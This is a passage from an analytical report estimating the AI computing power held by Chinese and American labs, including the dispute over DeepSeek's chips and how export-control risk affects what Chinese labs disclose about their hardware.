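|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
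| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| **Sum** | **1.75 million** | **2.84 million** | **4.82 million** |

Adding the ends like this assumes that if one component is at its lowest, all the others are too. Each has about a 5% chance of being below its low figure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four fall below theirs is about one in 160,000. Usually some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel.

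A common way to combine independent errors is to square each component's distance from its median, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 0.6 million on the low side and 1.2 million on the high side, so the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

That narrower range would be right only if the components' ranges were right and their errors were independent, but some of the errors are probably shared. The count includes every chip ever sold, even those that have since broken down. If a tenth of them no longer work, every component that consists of purchased chips is too high. The estimates of smuggled and rented chips both depend on how much journalists have failed to discover, so if reporters have missed more than ChinaTalk assumed, both are too low. Shared errors don't cancel, and a large enough one could put the true figure outside even the wider range.

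Replacing only the smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e raises the supply-side total to about 3.05 million and turns the near-perfect match with Corvino's figure into a 9% gap.

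## Estimates for individual labs

A national total doesn't show how much computing capacity any one lab has. DeepSeek does little except build and serve AI models, so the main difficulty is finding its chips. With ByteDance and Alibaba, an analyst also has to work out what share of the company's chips its AI lab can use, because these companies also use chips to recommend videos, run shopping sites and serve cloud customers.

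How a country's chips are divided among labs matters because they aren't all used for the same model. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that success in AI depends on how much compute goes into a single project. On that view, China could catch up even with a smaller national stock of chips if it concentrated them better than the United States does.

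### Dividing a parent company's chips

The best-documented attempts to divide up a company's chips concern American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the calculation for Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. The researchers start with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. They assume that 69% of this, or 3.4 million, was running, because new chips take time to install.

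Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business that year. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, to cover business customers who use Gemini, and 57% of the other half:

DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

The result is about 1.6 million H100e. Google supplied the even split, but the 35% and 57% are largely judgement. For example, Epoch AI reasons that business use of Gemini probably took less than a million H100e because Google trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI in that market. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%.

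The computing power of Meta's AI lab is harder to estimate because the company also needs large numbers of AI chips for the models that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, though that spending covered more than chips. Industry analysts said on a podcast that recommendation systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI uses evidence like this to estimate that the lab accounts for between 33% and 80% of the company's compute, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy".

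ByteDance has both problems because it runs recommendation systems like Meta's and a cloud business like Google's. It is also private, so it doesn't have to report publicly to shareholders. Alibaba publishes accounts, but its cloud revenue doesn't show how many chips its Qwen models use. No published breakdown for either company appears to be as detailed as Epoch AI's for Google.

Even with excellent information about a firm's purchases, outsiders couldn't estimate its lab's computing power precisely. In 2025 IFP reported that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. At 0.15 H100 equivalents each, the full order would supply about 195,000 H100 equivalents. If the firms' labs received the same share as Meta's, they would get between 64,000 and 156,000.

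The share can also change without any chips moving. A company can give its lab more servers before a big training run and return them to video recommendations afterwards.

### How well outsiders know the American labs

Epoch AI published a dataset of compute use by individual labs in September 2026, but it covers only five American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

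| Lab | H100e | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips, multiplied by an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips, multiplied by an estimated share |
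| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 | Mostly two data centres in Memphis |

No Chinese lab has disclosed its power use or its cloud bill, the two figures Epoch AI used to estimate OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of Nvidia's servers, then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The bill implied the equivalent of 1.64 million Nvidia H100 chips, 6% less than the estimate based on power.

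The evidence for Anthropic is worse because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote to its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for errors in the memo.

The estimates for Google's and Meta's labs have the widest ranges, mainly because outsiders don't know what share of each company's chips its lab uses. They do know a good deal about both companies' chip purchases. An estimate for ByteDance's lab has the same weakness, and outsiders also know much less about which chips ByteDance has and how many.

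### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. High-Flyer bought AI chips for its trading research before the American controls began. Its engineers described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. This is the best-supported figure in the dispute, because the cluster's builders published it and DeepSeek later acknowledged using A100s for early experiments. But 10,000 A100s amount to only 3,200 H100e, and High-Flyer may have kept some of them for trading.

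In January 2025, Alexandr Wang gave a much larger estimate, telling the television channel CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of the export controls. He spoke after DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20 and before a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day within about a week of the release, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

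Wang offered no evidence that DeepSeek had a hidden stock of H100s. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold training data to American AI developers, and such a stock would have suggested that his customers' heavy spending still made sense. DeepSeek would also have needed more than a third of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, going by CNAS's median estimate of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis published its own estimate at the end of that month. The total was also about 50,000 chips, but it was a mix of Hopper models: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, some still on order. SemiAnalysis listed High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s separately and thought that the fund and the lab shared the hardware.

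The 50,000 Hoppers come to 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's figure. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had already written in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, so Wang may have repeated that number but changed "Hopper" to "H100". The mistake would matter much less for serving users, because the mixed fleet has about the same total memory bandwidth as 56,000 H100s.

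SemiAnalysis sells data and analysis to investors and technology companies. It has no obvious interest in overstating how many chips DeepSeek has, and customers would presumably leave if its estimates were often wrong. But striking claims bring attention to a subscription business, and outsiders can't inspect its private sources.

Later evidence supports only parts of the list. DeepSeek's papers confirm that it had H800s, but account for only 2,048. In June 2025, US officials alleged that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s but gave no number, so their allegation supports including H100s on the list but not the figure of 10,000.

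In December 2025, The Information reported that thousands of Blackwell chips had been smuggled, and two months later a US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells. DePue's study of the V4 weights strongly supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but not the claim that they were smuggled. V4's training probably took 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, equal to 7,500 to 10,000 H100e, which is consistent with The Information's figure of "thousands".

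In the leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang put DeepSeek's resources at about 20,000 "H-equivalents". Naslovi.net's *DeepSeek* (2026), a Serbian summary of his remarks, adds that most of this had arrived in the previous month or two. The transcript leaked in July, but the file dates the meeting to 20 May. If Liang was right, DeepSeek had less than 10,000 H100e until spring 2026.

| Source | Date | Chips | H100e | Later evidence |
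|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's engineers | 2024 | 10,000 A100s | 3,200 | DeepSeek confirmed using A100s, but gave no number |
| Wang | January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | Officials alleged "large volumes"; nothing supports the number |
| SemiAnalysis | January 2025 | 50,000 mixed Hoppers | 24,500 | DeepSeek confirmed some H800s |
| The Information | December 2025 | Thousands of smuggled chips | Unclear | V4's weights match Blackwell, but don't show where the chips were |
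| Liang, in the leaked transcript | May 2026 | About 20,000 H-equivalents | 20,000 | DeepSeek has not confirmed it |

Liang's account is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's, let alone Wang's. Perhaps many of the H20s never arrived, or Liang was leaving out chips that belonged to High-Flyer. He might also have understated the fleet because he was asking investors for money, and a chip shortage would help justify the request. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s now looks very unlikely. SemiAnalysis's figure was probably higher than the number of chips DeepSeek itself could use, but that conclusion depends on a transcript that nobody has authenticated.

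AI Futures Project's estimate that DeepSeek "barely has 1%" of the world's advanced compute is also too high by these standards. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about a third of that by the end of 2024. One per cent would have been about 67,000 H100e at the start of 2025 and about 200,000 at the end.

### Pilz and Khan's projections

In December 2026 Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan published projections for IFP that compare five American labs with five Chinese ones. The American labs average 1.37 million B300e and the Chinese labs 130,000, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The 80% interval for the ratio is 6 to 18.

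| | B300e | 80% interval | Average US lab has |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 180,000–690,000 | 4 times as much |
| Average of the five Chinese labs | 130,000 | | 10 times as much |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 20,000–64,000 | 39 times as much |

Seed is the part of ByteDance that develops its AI models, so the projection depends on how much of ByteDance's fleet is assigned to Seed. Seed's 350,000 B300e is more than half of the total for all five Chinese labs, which is about 650,000. The other four average only 75,000, and an American lab has about 18 times that many. The ten-to-one ratio, though a fair summary of the two groups, is therefore inaccurate for nearly every individual Chinese lab.

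These figures depend heavily on the numerical precision used to compare chips, but Epoch AI's data provides a check. The five American labs in that data averaged 1.23 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 8-bit precision, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, which makes Pilz and Khan's American average 3.4 million H100e, 2.8 times Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that world compute would roughly triple during 2026, so 3.4 million is about what an analyst would predict for the end of that year.

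Rating the B300 at 4-bit precision would put the American labs' average above 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The five labs together would then use over 50 million, nearly all the AI compute in the world even after it had tripled. The 8-bit rating is clearly the better reading, and it makes DeepSeek's 35,000 B300 equivalents about 88,000 H100e.

The method produces a range for each lab. Seed's runs from about half the central estimate to about twice it, and DeepSeek's limits also differ from its central estimate by nearly equal factors. Such ranges typically result from multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as the size of a fleet, the share that is running and the share that goes to the lab. An error in any one of them changes the result proportionally, so the upper limit is further from the central estimate in absolute terms than the lower limit is.

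Comparing the Chinese ranges directly with Epoch AI's is also misleading, because the Chinese ranges are 80% intervals and Epoch AI's are 90% intervals, which are wider for the same estimate. If the Chinese estimates are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for DeepSeek would be about 17,000 to 75,000, with a high end 4.4 times the low end. For Seed, the ratio would be 5.6. The highest ratio among the five American labs is 2.7.

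Most of the uncertainty in the 10-to-1 ratio probably comes from the Chinese estimates. Errors in the five American estimates would partly cancel if they were independent, leaving a 90% range of only about 18% on either side of Epoch AI's average for 2025. Growth since then adds uncertainty, but not nearly enough to explain the ratio's range of 6 to 18. Errors would cancel less in the Chinese average because Seed makes up so much of it.

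The projection for Seed depends heavily on rented chips. Oracle's cluster in Johor might eventually provide ByteDance with 250,000 B300e, 70% of the central estimate for Seed, but ByteDance could use part of it for other work, and the new remote access rule could prevent Oracle from finishing it. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relays a South China Morning Post estimate of Chinese access to foreign clouds of 1 million H100e in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals 400,000 B300e, 40% less than Pilz and Khan's estimate of 670,000 for all Chinese renting.

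Documents about individual labs cover far smaller amounts. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, that is 256 B300s, perhaps a tenth of what Moonshot needed to train Kimi K3. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such documents can show that a lab had a certain chip, but adding up only the documented deals would give a tiny fraction of the compute these labs must be using.

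Estimates of future computing power may be even less certain. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Analysts know much less about the real speed of those suppliers' chips than about Nvidia's.

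IFP campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports. It called the continued sale of H20s a mistake, and Khan co-wrote *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The paper warned that selling China the B30A, a planned chip with half the B300's performance at half the price, would depart from a strategy of denying powerful compute to rivals.

It isn't clear which way this interest would bias the numbers. IFP could use a big American lead to argue that the controls work and are worth keeping, or a large Chinese stock of rented chips to argue that they need strengthening. The agreement with Epoch AI's American figures is some reassurance, though the two groups aren't wholly independent, since Pilz gave Epoch AI feedback on its May article. Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that has done paid work for OpenAI, but it's hard to see how that would affect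 a chip count, and the group publishes its models for others to check.

### Why memory bandwidth narrows the gap

The American labs' advantage falls from about 10:1 to 6.2:1 when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, because many of the chips available in China have memory that is fast relative to their arithmetic.

The H20 shows the largest gap between estimates based on arithmetic speed and those based on memory bandwidth. It is worth 0.06 B300 equivalents (B300e) by its rated 8-bit arithmetic speed but 0.5 by bandwidth, because its memory supplies 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's 8. Huawei specifies the same bandwidth for its Ascend 950DT, which is worth about 0.2 B300e by arithmetic and 0.5 by bandwidth. An H100 is worth roughly 0.4 by either measure.

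The ratio's drop from 10.5 (before rounding) to 6.2 means the Chinese fleets have about 1.7 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the American ones. If all the other chips on both sides had the B300's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, H20s would need to supply only about a tenth of the Chinese labs' arithmetic to explain the difference.

The bandwidth ratio is the better guide to how chips compare when generating replies for users, while the arithmetic ratio is better for large training runs. Neither accounts for software or the links between chips, which tend to favour Nvidia. The gap between two chips can vary widely with the workload. IFP estimated that the H200 and Blackwell were nearly equal for many serving tasks, but that Blackwell had an advantage of up to five times on the serving tasks that suit it best and 1.5 times in training.

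### Adding up DeepSeek's reported chips

According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek holds about 20,000 H-equivalents and about 16,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips. Converting both figures into B300e at 8-bit ratings allows a comparison with Pilz and Khan's interval.

| Reported holding | Conversion | B300e |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H-equivalents | Divide by 2.5 | 8,000 |
| 16,000 Ascend 950s | 0.5 H100e each, then divide by 2.5 | 3,200 |
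| **Total** | | **11,200** |

Liang's own ratio of four Huawei chips to one Blackwell changes the second line to 4,000 and the total to 12,000. High-Flyer's A100s would add at most 1,300 if the 20,000 left them out. The 20,000 may already include the Huawei chips, in which case the total is only 8,000.

These totals are all below 20,000 B300e, the bottom of Pilz and Khan's 80% interval, and their central estimate is about three times the sum. If their range has the usual shape, it implies only about a 1% chance of a figure as low as 12,000. The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same chips at the same time.

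They probably describe different times. Liang spoke in May and said DeepSeek was expanding very aggressively. Money is unlikely to have limited the expansion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the company raised nearly $16 billion in one funding round. Going from 12,000 to 35,000 B300e would cost about $1.6 billion at $70,000 per Blackwell, a tenth of what it raised. Getting the chips would be harder. If they all came from Huawei, DeepSeek would need about 115,000 more 950-series chips, which is more than a tenth of Somala's estimate of Huawei's full-year output of that series.

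DeepSeek still seemed short of compute late in the year. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) cites November reports of new limits on non-paying users, including daily caps and a maximum input length. DeepSeek also cut off long conversations, which use more computing power. These limits make the top of the interval less likely, but they don't rule out 35,000 B300e, because demand for a popular free service can exceed the capacity of almost any fleet.

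Liang's figure may also cover only chips that DeepSeek owned, whereas Pilz and Khan estimate the compute that a lab can use. If so, his figure would leave out a rented Blackwell cluster. Based on the best estimates for V4, that cluster would add 3,000 to 4,000 B300e. With the A100s included, the total would then be at most about 17,000, which is still below the interval.

The numbers in the transcript could be wrong. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* and warned that it came from speech recognition and that an AI had then tidied it up. The text doesn't distinguish between speakers, and Huxiu couldn't check it against a recording. Feng (2026) also attributed the remarks to Liang in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, but this doesn't make the individual figures more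 reliable.

At least one comparison in the transcript conflicts with other evidence. According to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, DeepSeek was trying to catch up with its American rivals using a twentieth of their compute. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H100e, that would put its rivals at 400,000, but OpenAI had about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, and even SpaceXAI had more than 600,000. Liang may have meant only the compute that American labs devote to research, or may have been speaking loosely.

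A range of 20,000 to 35,000 B300e, the lower half of Pilz and Khan's interval, therefore seems the most plausible for DeepSeek at the end of 2026. It allows for substantial growth since May without assuming that the company solved its supply problem within a few months. A figure somewhat below 20,000 is also plausible, and should be given more than the 10% chance that their interval implies.

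## How export-control risk affects what firms disclose

Much of the uncertainty about DeepSeek's chips would disappear if the company published an inventory. No Chinese lab appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't publish one, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. Export controls probably explain much of why labs stopped naming their training chips in 2026. They are a weaker explanation for why labs don't disclose how many chips they have in total, because most American companies don't either.

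### How a published chip count can threaten supply

Suppose Moonshot had written that it trained Kimi K3 on 3,000 GB300s in Thailand. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the cluster would fill about 42 racks. Reporters would then only need to find out which operators in Thailand had received that many, and the operator's name would lead them to the server maker and the distributor.

Publication could also change those companies' legal position, because a supplier's liability depends on what it knows. A server maker that had never asked about an operator's tenants could hardly claim ignorance once Moonshot had described the arrangement in a paper. Its safest response would be to stop shipping, even if it had done nothing wrong, so a lab can lose a supply route without anyone bringing a case.

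The risk is greater if the chips reached China without a licence. A lab that reported their number and model would supply evidence against itself and its dealer. General Prohibition Ten covers servicing such chips as well as buying and using them, so a repair company that had read the paper would also be at risk.

A lab whose access is lawful also has reason to keep quiet, because the rules can change suddenly. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed organisations, with immediate effect, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Within weeks, the US government said it would delay the rule for at least a year. A company newly covered by the rule would have become restricted and then unrestricted again in the same autumn.

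Disclosing rented chips carries a similar risk. In October 2026, a lab could have accurately described a large cluster it rented in Johor, only for that cluster to need a new licence within months. The description would still be online, and officials could use it to decide which data centre to ask about first. Lawyers also disagree about whether some clusters that foreign companies built for a single Chinese tenant were ever lawful, so a lab can't be sure BIS will agree that its arrangement is lawful.

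Exposure can end a supply route, as it did when Megaspeed lost first Nvidia and then a large data-centre operator. But journalists and officials exposed Megaspeed, and there seems to be no public case of a lab losing chips because of its own technical report.

Investigators use what Chinese organisations publish. C4ADS found restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, and Will DePue examined the labs' published model weights for signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A lab's lawyers could reasonably expect investigators to examine the hardware section of a paper in the same way.

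### Zhipu's blacklisting

Zhipu's case is the clearest evidence of the export-control risk Chinese labs face. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the company and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, in a rule that covered 11 Chinese organisations (*Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List*, 2025). Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*.

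The Commerce Department said it listed the companies because their AI research advanced China's military modernisation, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. That reason is unrelated to how much Zhipu had published about its chips, so its listing doesn't show that openness about hardware puts a lab on the list.

Being on the list made it harder for Zhipu to raise money. When the company sold shares in Hong Kong at the end of 2025, a separate US investment rule barred Americans from buying them until public trading began, because Zhipu was listed. Other labs that want to sell shares have a clear reason to avoid the same restriction. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that Moonshot, then valued at $35 billion, was already discussing a funding round that would come before its own stock market listing.

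The effect on Zhipu's computing capacity is less clear. The company told investors that its designation had caused no material harm, and its spending seems to support this. It spent 1,145 million yuan on computing services for research and development in the first half of 2025, 90% more than in the first half of 2024 and 21% more than in the second half. Higher prices could account for some of the increase, and Zhipu had reason to reassure investors. Still, the company clearly kept renting a lot of capacity after its designation.

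Zhipu did not have to disclose how many chips it rented, but its spending figures also allow a rough estimate. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the bill for the first half of 2025 was about $159 million. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 18,000 H800s running continuously for six months. The estimate falls to about 12,000 at $3 and rises to about 24,000 at $1.50. For the whole of 2024, it is about 12,000 at $2. Zhipu may have rented slower and cheaper Chinese chips instead, in which case the number would be higher. Even so, stock-exchange rules produced better evidence of Zhipu's capacity than most labs' technical reports provide of theirs.

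### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Zhipu said the listing had done little harm because the company "did not rely on any EAR item" (anything covered by the US Export Administration Regulations) between 2022 and June 2025. This is surprising at first, because those regulations cover Nvidia's AI chips, and the newest Zhipu model that DePue could read matches Nvidia's Hopper generation.

Renting could reconcile the two, since BIS had earlier advised that the regulations didn't cover cloud computing. Zhipu could have trained on rented Nvidia chips for years and still been truthful, in the legal sense, when it said it didn't rely on controlled items. The newest model may also date from after June 2025. Either way, investors can learn about Zhipu's legal exposure from the statement, but very little about its hardware.

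MiniMax worded its disclosure with similar care, telling investors that it had developed its products without directly using US technology to any material extent. Its later models are consistent with the use of Nvidia chips, but using a cloud provider's chips might not count as "direct" use. MiniMax also warned that export controls could prevent its suppliers in China from getting hardware, which could seriously harm its operations.

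Zhipu warned more specifically that US officials were calling for tighter control of cloud rentals, and that it could not rule out new limits on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies for AI training. BIS issued such a rule less than eleven months later. So by the end of 2025, at least one leading lab and its lawyers already thought Washington might soon restrict rentals that were still legal.

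Companies selling shares have to list every serious risk they can think of, and much of the language in these documents is standard. The warnings are still the closest thing to direct testimony from the labs, because the companies could face legal trouble for misleading investors. They show that both companies took the threat to their supply seriously, but neither told investors that it withholds hardware details because of that threat.

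### What insiders have said, and what outsiders infer

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang blamed the export controls for DeepSeek's silence about its supposed 50,000 H100s. Wang didn't work at DeepSeek and cited no one who did. His explanation also made the claim that DeepSeek had the chips very hard to disprove, because the company would be silent about them whether it was hiding them or had none.

The leaked session with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is better evidence, if the transcript is genuine. Liang apparently discussed DeepSeek's chips with investors in private, in more detail than the company had ever given in public. That suggests DeepSeek had the figures and saw some risk or disadvantage in publishing them. Liang's reported frustration at the leak adds little evidence, since any founder would be frustrated to have a private investor discussion made public.

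The units in the transcript may be more revealing. Liang identified some of the chips as Huawei's but gave his other total in "H-equivalents", a measure of computing power that does not show whether the chips are H800s, H100s, Blackwells or a mixture. A cautious executive might choose it for this reason, but it is also a convenient way to add up a mixed fleet, and analysts with nothing to hide often use similar units.

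Suppliers have disclosed little that helps outsiders estimate Chinese labs' computing power. Nvidia maintains that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s, a claim that protects both companies. The four big American cloud providers refused to tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China. Renting to those companies was generally lawful at the time, so the providers may have feared political criticism or new rules. But cloud companies routinely keep customer information confidential, and they would probably have refused a similar question about banks.

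### Disclosure before and after Blackwell

A better test compares what the same labs disclosed before and after they moved from Hopper chips, which they could have bought legally as H800s, to Blackwell chips, which have always needed a licence for China. Unemployment Labs notes which models in its main comparison had developers who disclosed the training chip.

| Lab | Models matching Hopper | Chip disclosed | Models matching Blackwell | Chip disclosed |
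|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | H800 | V4-Flash, V4-Pro | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | H800 for both | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro | No |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | No | M3 | No |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | No | Ling-3.1-flash | No |

The labs disclosed the chip for three of the five Hopper models and none of the six Blackwell models. If three of the 11 models were picked at random, all three would be Hopper models about 6% of the time.

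That figure overstates the evidence, because a lab that doesn't name its chips for one model probably won't for the next. DeepSeek described both V4 models in one report, so they reflect a single decision. Counting those two models once, and leaving out K2.5 and K3.1-Pro as repeats, raises the probability to about 21%. In practice the comparison rests on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both named the H800 and then stopped naming their chips. MiniMax and Ant Group add little evidence, since the study records no disclosure for their last Hopper models either.

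The timing of Moonshot's disclosures fits the legal explanation quite well. In January 2026 it was still naming the H800, more than two years after Nvidia could last sell that chip to China without a licence. Six months later, it published nothing about the chip used to train K3. A Chinese company could have bought an H800 lawfully in 2023. There is no similar innocent explanation for a GB300 in China, and disclosing the use of one in Malaysia or Thailand would raise questions about the company renting it out.

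*DeepSeek-V4* omits the type of chip, the number of chips and the GPU-hours, all of which DeepSeek had given for V3. DeepSeek wasn't hiding the scale of the run, because the paper gives enough detail for anyone to work out how much arithmetic the training took.

Competent analysts would have concluded from the GPU-hours and the number of operations that the chips were faster than H800s. At the 3.4 million chip-hours estimated earlier for Blackwells, each chip would have averaged about 0.79 petaflops of useful work. That is 80% of an H800's 16-bit rating, more than twice the utilisation DeepSeek achieved on V3. A lab that wanted to conceal its chip model would therefore have to withhold the GPU-hours too.

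Some of the decline in disclosure began before Blackwell, however. In July 2025, Moonshot said it had trained Kimi K2 on H800s but didn't say how many, whereas DeepSeek had given a number seven months earlier. Legal risk doesn't explain this omission well, since the sensitive fact about an H800 is when and how a company got it, and Moonshot had already disclosed using them. It more likely left out the number for ordinary competitive reasons.

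### Greater openness about Chinese chips

Developers seem more willing to disclose how many chips they used when the chips are Chinese. Meituan reported more than 50,000 for LongCat-2.0, and the developers of Index SLM and JuZhou 1.0 gave exact counts. Among the recent Nvidia-trained models in this comparison, only DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came with a chip count.

The comparison is unfair because Index SLM and JuZhou used only 128 and 224 chips, respectively. Competitors would learn little from those numbers, and a company with such a small cluster has little to protect. That leaves Meituan as the only developer of a very large model to report a count of Chinese chips, and it didn't name the manufacturer.

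Chinese chips may also carry some legal risk, because some Ascend 910Cs contain TSMC dies that Huawei obtained despite US controls. General Prohibition Ten could in principle apply to anyone who knowingly uses these chips. If Meituan's chips were Ascends, that risk would give it a reason to publicize how many it used without naming the make. The manufacturer might also have asked Meituan not to name it, or Meituan might have used more than one supplier.

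Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the role of Chinese hardware. Beijing wants them to buy it, state customers may prefer it, and Huawei can use a famous model to sell chips. They can exaggerate without saying anything false. For example, "trained on Ascend" could refer only to late fine-tuning. Zhipu told investors that its models worked with more than 40 chip platforms, but this describes where customers can run the models, not where Zhipu trains them.

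An analyst who added up public announcements would overestimate how much of the labs' hardware is Chinese-made, because the total would omit the most sensitive Nvidia chips but include every Chinese cluster worth advertising.

### Trade secrecy

American labs face no comparable risk from the export controls, yet they also publish little about their hardware. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. A chip count helps rivals estimate a lab's costs, judge when its next model might be ready and guess how much it depends on its suppliers.

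*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) identifies large AI computing clusters from public sources and estimates what share of all chips of each kind they contained by early 2025. This allows a rough comparison between countries.

| Chip | Share found in public sources |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | about 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google's own chips (TPUs) | less than 4% |
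| Nvidia's models for China (A800, H800 and H20) | about 2% |

Nvidia's chips for China were at least ten times harder to find than its H100s. According to estimates in You and colleagues' data, Nvidia had sold roughly 1.3 million of them by then, but the researchers could locate only about 27,000. Nearly all of these chips were legal when Chinese companies bought them, so their owners either worried about more than current law or had other reasons not to disclose them.

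The search for Google's chips suggests that reasons other than export controls could be enough to explain a low count. Google designs its own TPUs, and no export rule threatens its supply, but the researchers still found less than 4% of them. They found none of Apple's AI clusters. Many H20s are probably also in small groups that answer users' questions, and a search for large clusters would miss those even if their owners disclosed everything.

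The same researchers could match about half of the largest training runs worldwide to a cluster, and a slightly higher share of the Chinese runs. Until early 2025, then, Chinese labs were at least as open as other labs about the hardware behind individual models. Their disclosure changed after that, and they may simply have started to behave like the American labs, which were already secretive, as the stakes rose.

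Trade secrecy probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek withheld the name of the chip used for V4, because the company released the model's weights and described its methods in detail, and competitors could use both. Trade secrecy may better explain why DeepSeek has never published the total number of chips it has, since it withheld that figure even when all the chips it had admitted to using were lawful.

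### Pressure from Beijing

A Chinese lab may fear its own government more than the US government. The Chinese government has been slow to approve imports of the H200 and has encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. A lab that announced it had trained its best model on American hardware could embarrass officials and lose favours it needs, such as subsidised power or state contracts.

The labs seem to avoid naming the chips they used for training, but not every mention of Nvidia. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance have all continued to mention the company in reports, launch posts or job advertisements.

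Beijing could still care specifically about new purchases. Owning H800s from 2023 doesn't show whether a company is loyal now, but a new order for thousands of GB300s is a decision to pass over Huawei. If so, pressure from Beijing would make companies talk openly about old Hoppers and stay silent about Blackwells, just as fear of Washington would, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations.

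Licensed H200s could help show why firms don't disclose their use of Blackwell chips. These H200s are lawful under US rules but unwelcome to some officials in Beijing, and several big Chinese internet companies reportedly have some. If those companies name the H200 when they publish models trained on it, fear of US enforcement will look like the main reason for the silence about Blackwell. If they don't, Beijing's disapproval or trade secrecy will look more important. Ant International has already named the H200 as the chip it uses to serve its models, but it didn't say where the chips are, so its case doesn't settle the matter.

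### Relations with investors

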